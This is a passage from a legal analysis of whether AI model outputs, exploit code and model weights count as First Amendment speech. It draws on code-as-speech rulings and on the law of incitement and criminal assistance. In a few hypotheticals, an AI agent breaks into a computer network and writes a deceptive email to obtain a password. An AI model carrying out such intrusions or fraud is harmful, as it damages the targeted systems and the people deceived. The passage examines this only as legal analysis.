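Critics attacked this use of Barrett's opinion, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the result unfortunate. Barrett was discussing software that removes other people's posts, whereas Character.AI's chatbot composes sentences for someone to read. Barthold adds that the order disregards the value of information to the person who receives it. He identifies a real tension, because Conway let the firm rely on its users' rights but then looked for an expressive choice by the producer, which a listener's right may not require. The digital-rights group EFF argued in its brief that chatbot output can involve developers' and users' choices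 as well as readers' interests.

Conway's order also allowed product-liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over the "ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction between design and content supports comparing a safeguards duty to product-safety law, but only where a developer can comply without limiting what its model explains. Barthold calls even a general duty of care "a duty to censor" when the product's whole function is to produce speech.

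The January 2026 settlement also covered several similar suits, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or seek to reopen it. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's provisional view and does not bind other courts.

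### Anthropic v. Department of War

The AI company Anthropic won a larger First Amendment victory in 2026, in a dispute over military contracts. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

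Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment (a ruling without trial on undisputed facts) on its First Amendment claim and most of its other claims. Her order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rests on retaliation, for which Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the response.

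The protected activity was the company's own statements about its "redlines", including the essays, interviews and public statement of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government argued that a contract dispute involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei was discussing the proper limits of the government's use of AI, a matter of public concern. This reasoning would apply equally to an aircraft maker that criticised how the government flew its planes.

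Lin did not decide whether Claude's answers are speech or whether training Claude is expression. Anthropic had also alleged content and viewpoint discrimination, but she expressly left those theories undecided in a footnote. A developer challenging a law that requires refusals could cite the order for its treatment of national security. Lin deferred to the government on security matters in general but found no evidence that the administration's broad measures were necessary. Even on that point the comparison is loose, because the administration had punished one critic, while Congress would be legislating for all developers and could assemble evidence about weapons.

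The order may not settle the matter. At the time of the August ruling, the government's appeal of the March injunction was on hold until the federal appeals court in Washington decided a related case.

### Whether training a model's values is expression

In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, proposed a theory that avoids the dispute over whether a model's answers are speech, and whose. It starts from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Anthropic writes a long statement of values, which it calls a constitution, and trains Claude on it. Özden argues that writing the document is expression and that training is too, because researchers must judge how well the model has absorbed the values. In Özden's view, the finished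 expressive work is the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Forcing Anthropic to instil values it rejects would therefore resemble forcing the designer to make the website.

Özden claims a practical advantage over theories that protect only a model's answers. Under those theories, the government might compel a company to retrain its model and hand over the weights, and then run the model itself. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier and McMullan, 2026) also treats regulating the contents of such documents as a First Amendment problem.

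The argument has two weak points. In *303 Creative* both sides agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court did not have to decide what makes a product expressive, as it would for a model's billions of numerical parameters. Özden also assumed that Anthropic could satisfy the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution. That assumption fits poorly with Lin's later order, in which Lin described the restrictions on military use as purely contractual and wrote that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

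Even if a court accepted the theory, it would seldom apply to a duty to withhold. *303 Creative* protects people from having to create a message they oppose, whereas a mandated refusal requires a developer to withhold information. In Özden's own example, a law against training civilian robots to kill would regulate training, but a manufacturer could comply with a law that no civilian robot may kill by adding a software filter or changing the hardware. A developer who runs a model on its own servers could similarly block weapons answers with a separate filter, without changing the model's values.

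The theory would matter more if a statute dictated the values a developer had to write into its model. It might also matter for an open-weight model, whose developer cannot rely on filters and might have to change the training. Özden expects intermediate scrutiny where a neutral law leaves retraining as the only way to comply. That expectation would not help defend an output ban that names biological weapons, because such a ban is not content-neutral. To use the theory, the developer would also have to sincerely disagree with the required values, which is unlikely if it already trains its models to refuse the same requests.

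### The four requests, and an agent's acts

The theories give different results for the four sample requests. The table shows how well each theory supports First Amendment coverage. A covered answer may still lose protection, for example if it is part of a crime.

| Request | Developer as speaker or editor | User as listener | User as author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook answer about a pathogen | Plausible, by comparison with a reference publisher | Strong | Depends on whether the student is writing something |
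| Laboratory troubleshooting for a weapon | Weak if the developer's own rules forbid it | Plausible, since a person reads the advice and applies it | Weak |
| Working exploit code | Weak if the developer's own rules forbid it | Good for someone who studies the code, weaker for someone who only runs it | Plausible for a researcher who will publish it |
| Agent told to carry out an intrusion | Weak | Weak for the intrusion, better for any explanation | Covers the user's own words at most |

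The laboratory request shows why a government should not rely on arguing that the First Amendment doesn't cover a model's answers. The answer consists of words that a person reads, understands and decides whether to follow, so a court that accepts listeners' rights could hardly deny that those rights apply. The government's better argument is that the speech loses protection because of its connection with a planned attack.

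An agent's intrusion is the easiest of the four to place outside the First Amendment. Lin's order notes that Claude, when it has access to tools, can carry out tasks "without requiring ongoing user direction". It does this partly by generating text, since the commands one computer sends another are text. If generating text were enough to make an act speech, every remote break-in would be speech, including those that human hackers type by hand. The target computer executes the commands without weighing them as a reader would weigh an argument. The user instructs the agent in their own words, but that does not make the resulting break-in expression.

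The same agent may also write text for people, such as an explanation to the user of how the target network is arranged, or a deceptive email to persuade an employee to reveal a password. The explanation has a claim to First Amendment coverage because a person reads it, but the email would probably be unprotected as fraud. A statute against "AI assistance with cyberattacks" would apply to the explanation as well as the break-in, and a developer could challenge it on behalf of security researchers who want the explanation. That developer would have very little to challenge in a statute that only forbade agents to enter computer systems without authorisation, because it would not apply to the explanation.

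## Computer code and working instructions

An agent that breaks into a network sends text to machines, then writes a report for its user. Federal courts have dealt with the difference between text for machines and text for people since the 1990s, in disputes over software that could scramble messages, unlock DVDs or print guns. Their rulings bear directly on the sample request for exploit code. They also suggest how a court might treat a model's weights, and whether written instructions can be detailed enough to count as a tool.

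Programmers write source code in a language such as Python or JavaScript, which other programmers can read. A computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, a form meant for machines. When asked for a program, a model normally produces source code, often with an explanation in prose.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the federal government restricted the export of encryption software. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, a mathematical paper explaining it, and the source code of a program that used it. According to PBS's *Is Code Free Speech?*, the government required a licence for all three. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules kept him from teaching his algorithm, disclosing it at conferences or publishing it in journals, as Mark and Scher recount.

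In 1999, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority noted that cryptographers preferred source code to other ways of stating their ideas because it let them express a hypothesis exactly, test it and submit it to their peers. It therefore held that encryption source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. It gave no opinion on object code, because the record contained nothing about expressive uses of it. Judge Bright agreed with the result but added that source code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that respect. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code "a building tool". In his view, a scholar might share it to show colleagues the machine he had built, but its ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

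*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the case became moot before the rehearing. Lawyers still cite the decision for the idea that "code is speech", but Mark and Scher read it more narrowly. In their view, the court protected Bernstein's program because he used it the way scholars use speech, and a commercial product might not get the same protection.

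The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny and to consider what the code could do at that stage, but did not decide whether the export rules would pass.

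### Code for machines and code for people

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The company that sold it advised them to follow the signals without second-guessing. Although "buy" and "sell" are ordinary English words, the court held that the First Amendment did not cover the software when the company sold it for this use, because the signals were meant to produce a trade "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The court distinguished this from software distributed to convey information or opinions.

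A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the same court considered a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted both its source code and its object code online. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids trafficking in such tools. The court distinguished three audiences for a programmer's code:

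- Commands to a computer are never speech in the First Amendment sense.
- Communication with the ordinary user of a program may be speech, depending on whether it engages the user's mind. A brief human act that starts the program, such as a click, does not make the program's function speech.
- Communication with another programmer is speech, even in object code, because a skilled person can learn something from it.

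The court held that the First Amendment covered the code Corley had published, because other programmers could read it. It applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the statute targeted the program's capacity to decrypt a disc regardless of what a reader might learn from the code, and it upheld the law.

These differences matter in New York and California, which have both passed frontier AI laws. *Vartuli* and *Corley* bind federal trial courts in New York, while those in California have only a withdrawn opinion from the Ninth Circuit.

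### The Third Circuit's printable-gun decision

The fullest recent treatment comes from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general told it to stop publishing them for use by the state's residents. That November, the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files and similar code that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, some of whose members wanted the files, sued, arguing that all computer code is protected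 expression.

A unanimous panel rejected that argument in February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that judges cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". A challenger must show that the particular use of the code that the law burdens expresses or communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment.

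Krause thought *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score was mistaken, because playing and composing music are always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She also argued that an act's potential to teach somebody something is not enough to bring it under the First Amendment. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. If the potential to teach were enough, she reasoned, laws against distributing viruses and ransomware would be suspect, and so would damages claims over products that run on defective software.

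As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that their files were at least "information". They cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause called this a passing remark, since the Court went on to assume that the data was a mere commodity and struck the law down for suppressing marketing messages. The plaintiffs also cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which protected the disclosure of an illegally recorded phone call between union negotiators. Krause replied that the call concerned a public issue and that the Court had considered the purpose of delivering the tape, which was to let the recipient hear what it contained.

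She directed trial courts to consider five things: the technical nature of the code, how people use it in context, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. She did not rank them or say how much expression is enough. Her phrase "purely functional" suggests that one real expressive use brings code within the First Amendment. But a judge applying a list of factors may weigh expression against function, and could then find that code with a minor expressive use falls outside the Amendment.

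Krause compared such code to an aeronautical chart, relying on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In that case, two people fell gravely ill after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia, and they sued its publisher. They pointed to earlier decisions that treated inaccurate charts as defective products and held their publishers liable. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom book was "pure thought and expression". Krause also cited Robert Post, a First Amendment scholar. Post wrote that charts fall outside the Amendment because they invite their audience "to assume a position of dependence and to rely on them".

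The plaintiffs lost because their complaint lacked detail. It listed file formats without explaining which ones could run a printer, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. Some items, such as text files about federal firearms law, did not seem to fall under the New Jersey statute at all. The plaintiffs also claimed that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which Krause treated as a bare assertion. The trial judge had told them what was missing and offered them a chance to add detail, but they chose not to amend the complaint.

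The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the gun files are speech. It noted that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source and object code, and left that problem for another case. It rejected a claim that the statute was too vague, but did not consider whether the law was content-based, a prior restraint or overbroad. A federal dispute over the same company's files had settled in 2018, so, as von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* points out, no federal court has definitively ruled on the merits. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) judged that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection. That is plausible for a company that can describe who reads its code and why.

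### The petition to the Supreme Court

On August 10, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. Blackman and Flores argue for them in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third Circuit considered the code's function at the wrong stage. They say a court should first accept that code which communicates is speech, as the court did in *Junger*, and only then ask whether its practical effects justify a restriction. They compare code to incitement and true threats, which the Supreme Court treats as speech despite their harmful effects before asking when the government may punish them.

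Blackman and Flores also object that the five factors could require an expert's account of an unfamiliar technology before a plaintiff has gathered any evidence. They point out that the Supreme Court extended the First Amendment to films, the internet and video games when each was new. They also say the gun files do not run by themselves, because making a gun takes other software, equipment, materials and human judgement.

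The comparison with incitement works for code that a person reads but not for commands to a computer, because a speaker incites people by persuading them. Blackman and Flores largely accept this, writing that "the relevant line is communication to human beings". Under both their position and Krause's, the First Amendment would cover code that a programmer publishes for others to study but not code that only instructs a machine. They differ on how much a challenger must say about human readers at the outset. Defense Distributed's complaint failed because it did not meet that burden, but an AI company could meet it for much of its models' code by describing the security researchers and students who ask for it.

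Their claim that the other appeals courts had reached a consensus is also somewhat overstated. They cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), where the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that other appeals courts agreed that code is speech, but the government had conceded the point there. *Corley* supports them on code for programmers but contradicts any broader rule. The Third Circuit's approach has begun to spread. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida found it persuasive, applied the five factors in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and denied temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts.

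The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), No. 26-184, shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. On September 24 the Court requested a response. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) explains that a single justice can prompt such a request and that it does not guarantee the Court will take the case. The state filed its opposition on November 25. As of December 2, the Court had neither decided whether to hear the case nor listed a new date for discussing it.

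Even if the justices take the case, they may not reach the question about code. The petition also asks them to settle a dispute between two appeals courts over whether the suit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and they could decide only that question. If they adopted the *Junger* rule, lower courts would still have to decide what level of scrutiny applies to the New Jersey law and whether the law survives it.

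### Exploit code compared with written advice

The table applies the Third Circuit's five factors to a model's laboratory advice, to exploit code and to model weights.

| Factor | Laboratory troubleshooting in prose | Exploit code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Ordinary language | Usually source code | Billions of numbers or more |
| Use in context | A person reads it, judges it and does the work | A person studies it or runs it | Another program loads them to produce answers |
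| Who communicates with whom | The model's side with a person | One programmer with another, or a user with a machine | Mainly a developer with a machine |
| Purpose | To advise | To demonstrate a flaw, to use it, or both | To generate text and other output |
| What it communicates | A diagnosis and a remedy | How the flaw works, to a skilled reader | Almost nothing that a person can read directly |

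Exploit code is hard to classify because people can use the same program to study a flaw or simply to run it. A researcher who asks for it to understand a flaw, check a repair and publish the result resembles Bernstein's cryptographers. Someone who cannot read code and just wants a working program resembles the ordinary user in *Corley*. Krause's test depends on the particular use that the law burdens, so a developer challenging a law would point to the researcher, and the government would point to the other user. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment would cover the source code in both cases in the Sixth Circuit.

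*The same difference arises between printed code and a file.* Heritage Foundation's *How 3D Guns Became a Free Speech Issue*

 example concerns a how-to pamphlet that prints the code for a gun line by line, so that readers can type it into a computer. The think tank argues that there is no practical difference between that pamphlet and a file that the computer loads directly. *Corley* suggests that there is one, because a reader of the pamphlet might learn something from it, while a person who loads the file need not look at it. But the example does expose a weakness in any rule based on format. Someone who copies out the code without understanding it is only a slow way of loading the file.

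A legislature can make a restriction on code easier to defend by defining the forbidden program by what it does when run. New Jersey limited its law to files that can program a printer to make gun parts, and it let licensed manufacturers receive them. A statute on exploit code could similarly cover only programs that gain unauthorised access to a computer, and exempt people who test systems with the owner's consent. *Corley* would then support the government's claim that it was regulating function, though the law could still be challenged, because the court in *Corley* applied intermediate scrutiny. The sample output ban, which forbids "code for attacking a computer system", has no exemption for authorised testing. An assistance offence depends less on these distinctions because it applies to help with both code and prose.

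If a model explains why a software flaw exists and then supplies code that exploits it, a court could find that the First Amendment covers the explanation even if it does not cover the code. A textbook answer about a pathogen is an even easier case for coverage, since it resembles the mushroom encyclopedia. An agent's commands to a target computer fall into *Corley*'s first group, which is never speech.

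Language models also blur the boundary between prose and code, because an agent can carry out instructions in plain English. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Computer Code* suggested that gun-printing software could be seen as hardware, an instruction manual, or a book that someone tells a device to read and act on. Agents make the third view realistic for many computer tasks, since a page of written steps given straight to an agent works much as a program does. Krause's focus on how the text is actually used handles such cases better than a rule that treats all prose as speech and all code as machinery.

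### Whether detailed prose can be a product

A government defending a ban on AI outputs about biological weapons might argue that laboratory troubleshooting advice is also a tool. Post's description of charts fits some of this advice, because a novice who cannot judge it depends on it much as a pilot depends on a chart. *Vartuli* also supports the government's argument, since it shows that ordinary words can fall outside the First Amendment when the recipient is supposed to follow them automatically.

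*Winter* is a serious obstacle to this argument. The mushroom hunters relied on their encyclopedia for a decision that could kill them, and the court still treated the book as expression. It compared the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a compass, not to the compass itself. Advice on how to carry out a laboratory procedure looks more like such a book. Krause also relied on features of code that, in her view, take it outside "pure speech", so her reasoning does not readily extend to English sentences. The counsellor's words in *Chiles* also counted as speech, although clients often depend on such advice.

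The chart decisions also concerned a different kind of law, one that made publishers pay for errors in their charts. A mandated refusal would stop a model from giving accurate information, and liability for errors does not imply a power to do that.

The government's argument would be stronger if the user exercised no judgement. Suppose a model watched a user through a camera and issued one short command at a time, which the user carried out without understanding the procedure. That would be close to *Vartuli*. In the second sample request, by contrast, the user reads the model's diagnosis and decides what to try next, so a court would probably treat the model's answer as covered speech.

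### Model weights

Whether weights are speech matters most for a release licence or an export licence, which could stop a developer from publishing them at all. Opponents of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, argued that limits on distributing weights are censorship because weights are a kind of code and code is speech. Contributors to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, disagreed about the bill's merits but agreed that this objection was "quite weak".

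The main reason, given in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), is that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights serve primarily as machine-readable instructions. Mark and Scher agree and compare weights to object code. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train a model, because engineers write, discuss and refine them, but nobody discusses a model's parameters one by one. The "speech certainty" principle of Austin and Levy (2025) seems to support the same view, because training sets the weights and no programmer chooses each one.

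The comparison with object code is less decisive than Mark and Scher suggest. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code in *Bernstein*, though they write that it declined to protect it. *Corley* treated object code as speech when programmers share it with one another. The better argument against protecting weights is that they are harder to read than object code. A skilled programmer can work out what object code does, but even specialists largely do not understand how a large model's parameters produce its answers.

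Mark and Scher also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose structural plans serve a function while its architecture expresses something. They acknowledge that the comparison is difficult because a language model's function is itself to produce expression. An essay in Lawfare reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models have a clear claim to be "a form of pure speech themselves" because of how developers make them and what they make them from, and that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. The weakness of this view is that a machine that produces speech is not necessarily speech. A printing press also exists to produce expression, but the press itself conveys nothing to a reader.

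Under Krause's test, the result could depend on who publishes the weights and why. A university group might release a small model alongside a paper so that other researchers can check its findings. That purpose resembles the peer review that impressed the judges in *Bernstein*, and the group could describe it in a complaint. A company that releases a powerful model mainly so that customers can run it has a weaker claim. It might use Defense Distributed's argument that its files are "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves, since weights also need another program to run them. But in Krause's view, storing information did not make a chart speech.

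A developer could challenge a licence requirement for model releases without proving that weights are speech. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the licensing rules had a close enough connection to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with it, to create a risk of censorship. Blocking a model's release also blocks every lawful answer people would have got from it. The government could reply that users can get most of those answers from filtered models that companies run on their own servers. That reply is weaker for researchers who need the weights themselves, and it fails if the licence requirement also covers access to hosted models.

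## Incitement and assistance to crime

Even if a court accepts that a model's laboratory advice is speech, the government can argue that the advice loses protection because it helps someone commit a crime. The best-known rule on speech and crime, the incitement rule, seldom covers technical answers. The rules on soliciting and assisting crime fit them better, but nearly all of those rules depend on what the speaker knew or wanted.

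### The incitement test

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action," which requires intent, and is likely to produce such action. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, had told a 1964 rally filmed by a television crew that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the Court reversed the conviction.

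The Court applied the test strictly four years later in *Hess v. Indiana*. After police cleared antiwar demonstrators from a street in Bloomington, Gregory Hess said loudly that they would take the street "later" or "again" (witnesses disagreed about which word he used). A sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. The Court reversed his conviction because he had not addressed any particular person or group, and because his words were at worst a call for illegal action at some indefinite future time.

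Laboratory troubleshooting for a weapon would usually not qualify as incitement under this test. A model that explains why a step went wrong is not urging anyone to attack, and a person still correcting laboratory errors probably has weeks or months of work left, so no attack is imminent. The government's strongest argument is on likelihood if the person asking is building a weapon, but most people who ask about pathogens are not. Exploit code comes closer to meeting the imminence requirement because a user can run it within minutes, but it contains no advocacy. The test better fits a chatbot that urges an enraged user holding a gun to go ahead, and that speech would be unprotected even without technical information.

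The test also limits how far a government can rely on uplift alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) quotes *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the 2002 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography. The Court said that a government cannot ban speech merely because it raises the odds that someone will break the law at some unspecified later date. Uplift raises the odds in this way. But the Court added that the case involved no "attempt, incitement, solicitation, or conspiracy", which left room for rules about taking part in a crime.

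### Advocacy and instruction

Incitement law protects people who argue that breaking the law is right, but someone who explains how to break it may not be making an argument. *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997), a Department of Justice report that Congress requested, distinguished advocacy from the general publication of lawfully obtained information and from "speech acts" such as helping another person commit a crime. It concluded that the government can seldom punish people for publishing truthful information, even if the information is dangerous, but can punish speech acts with little First Amendment difficulty.

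In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Eugene Volokh explains why imminence matters less for instructions. The usual reason for requiring imminence is that listeners with time to think may cool down or hear a better argument. But Volokh points out that technical information mostly attracts people who plan ahead, and that instructions for a sophisticated bomb are at least as dangerous months before the attack as the day before.

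Justice John Paul Stevens expressed a similar view in *Stewart v. McCoy* (2002). Arizona had convicted a former gang leader who advised a gang on discipline and loyalty, and the Ninth Circuit had set the conviction aside under *Brandenburg*. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Stevens wrote separately that the imminence requirement might not suit speech with "a teaching function", and that the Court's cases had "not yet considered" how far the First Amendment protects it. His statement supports an argument for treating such speech differently, but it is not precedent because he wrote only for himself. He also did not say what a rule for such speech would contain.

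Volokh's definition of crime-facilitating speech, reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2004), covers information that helps people commit crimes, torts, acts of war or suicide, or get away with them. It includes a chemistry textbook, a realistic thriller, an article about a flaw in an operating system, and a newspaper report that names a witness. It would also cover all four sample requests to some degree, including the student's textbook answer.

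### Speech that is part of a crime

The main rule for speech that carries out a crime comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. Agreeing to do so would have violated Missouri's competition law, and a state court ordered the picketing to stop. The Supreme Court upheld the order, ruling that the First Amendment does not protect speech used as "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute". It reasoned that governments could otherwise hardly enforce laws against price-fixing and other conspiracies, which people carry out mostly by talking.

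*Giboney* requires a crime that exists independently of the speech. Otherwise, a legislature could make speech unprotected simply by forbidding it. Biological attacks and network break-ins are already crimes, so that requirement is met here. But the government must also show that a particular answer is part of such a crime, which is hard when the person asking hasn't committed one and doesn't plan to.

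Soliciting a crime is also unprotected. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the defendant had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by promising them citizenship through adult adoption, a route that did not exist. A federal statute made it a crime to "encourage or induce" a noncitizen to enter or stay in the country unlawfully. Hansen argued that those words could cover a vast amount of ordinary speech, such as advising a grandmother to stay with her family. The Court ruled 7–2 that they are terms of criminal law that cover only solicitation and facilitation, both of which require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act. Speech with that purpose is unprotected, so the statute was not overbroad. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent argued that the majority had rewritten the statute to save it.

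A court could save a loosely worded assistance offence in the same way, by reading "assist" to require intent. It would be harder to read an intent requirement into an output ban such as "No AI model may provide instructions for making a biological weapon", because the ban restricts software and is meant to stop the answer whatever anyone intended.

Under *Giboney* and *Hansen*, the First Amendment does not protect a user's instruction to an AI agent to break into a computer system. The same request to a human hacker would be solicitation. An AI agent cannot commit a crime in its own right, but federal law treats a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" as though that person had done it, so the instruction is the means by which the user commits the crime.

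The developer, by contrast, has at most helped. Aiding and abetting generally requires that someone commit the crime, and jurisdictions differ on what state of mind the helper must have. Federal law and many states require an intention to help. Some states, including Indiana and Wyoming, require only knowledge, according to Volokh. New York has a separate offence of criminal facilitation, which covers someone who provides the means for a crime while "believing it probable" that he is aiding a person who intends to commit one.

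### The murder manual in Rice v. Paladin

The leading decision on published instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland. In 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Horn's former husband had hired him. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, by mail from Paladin Press and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

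Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment barred the suit, so it agreed to an unusual set of facts. It accepted that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, and that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use it, on receipt, to plan and carry out murder for hire. It also accepted that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge still ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts that Perry had bought the book a year before the murders, and that the judge found no command in it to kill immediately.

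The Fourth Circuit reversed. It held that the First Amendment does not bar a civil claim for aiding and abetting, at least when the publisher has the specific purpose of assisting crime and gives help that goes beyond abstract advocacy. It relied on earlier cases about spoken and written help with crimes. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), the defendant had mailed instructions for making illegal drugs to customers he had never met. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), the Ninth Circuit distinguished a tax protester's general criticism of the tax laws from his direct help with false returns, and denied First Amendment protection only to the help.

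The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in 1998. The families did not have to prove a conspiracy or any continuing relationship between Paladin and Perry, as the Southern Poverty Law Center explains in *Murder By the Book*. Paladin settled in May 1999, shortly before trial. Its insurer paid the families several million dollars, and Paladin stopped selling the book. Opponents of censorship then posted the text online. Volokh found eight copies with two simple searches and concluded that the lawsuit had made the manual easier to obtain.

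*Rice* gives less support to a law requiring models to refuse than its facts suggest. The Fourth Circuit thought that, even without Paladin's concessions, a jury could infer criminal intent from the book's declared purpose, its praise of murder, its marketing and its lack of any other genuine use. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and its developer typically advertises those and trains the model to refuse requests for help with killing. The court also said that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. It had in mind publishers who address "large, undifferentiated audiences", and the developer of a popular chatbot also has such an audience.

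In another respect a chatbot is closer to an accomplice than Paladin was. The Fourth Circuit wrote that the manual was so detailed that "it is as if the instructor were literally present" at the crime. A user can describe a plan to a chatbot, report a failure and get advice that fits, which a reader cannot do with a printed book. That help resembles Freeman's work on individual tax returns more than a book sold to strangers, but no person on the supplying side knows about the plan.

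Distributing a computer program can also be criminal assistance. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of men who distributed a program for recording and analysing illegal bets. It held that the program was "too instrumental in and intertwined with" the crime to have First Amendment protection. A prosecutor could make the same argument about exploit code supplied to someone planning an intrusion. But in *United States v. McDanel* (2003), the Justice Department asked an appeals court to reverse a man's hacking conviction because the government had not proved that he revealed a security flaw to help intruders, rather than to press the software's producer to fix it.

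### The federal ban on teaching weapon-making

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching people to make explosives for criminal purposes, and the Senate passed it that June. House and Senate negotiators replaced it with the study that became the Justice Department's report. The Senate then added the ban to defence bills in 1996 and 1997, and negotiators removed it both times. In the 1997 debate, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), a supporter complained that the Senate had twice approved the amendment unanimously and then lost it in conference.

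The Justice Department's report helped the ban's supporters. It found that anyone could get detailed bomb-making instructions from reference books, underground publishers and the internet, and that criminals appeared to have used them. It also concluded that a slightly modified ban would be constitutional in most, if not all, of its applications. Congress enacted the modified version in 1999, with little debate, as part of a bill granting relief to a few named companies, including Kerr-McGee.

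The resulting provision, section 842(p)(2) of the federal criminal code, has two parts. Paragraph (A) makes it a crime to "teach or demonstrate the making or use of" explosives, weapons of mass destruction and other destructive devices, or to distribute information on the subject, "with the intent that the teaching, demonstration, or information be used for" a federal crime of violence. Paragraph (B) prohibits giving the same teaching or information to a person while "knowing that such person intends to use" it for such a crime. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. The section applies to companies as well as individuals, and its definition of a weapon of mass destruction includes weapons involving a biological agent or toxin.

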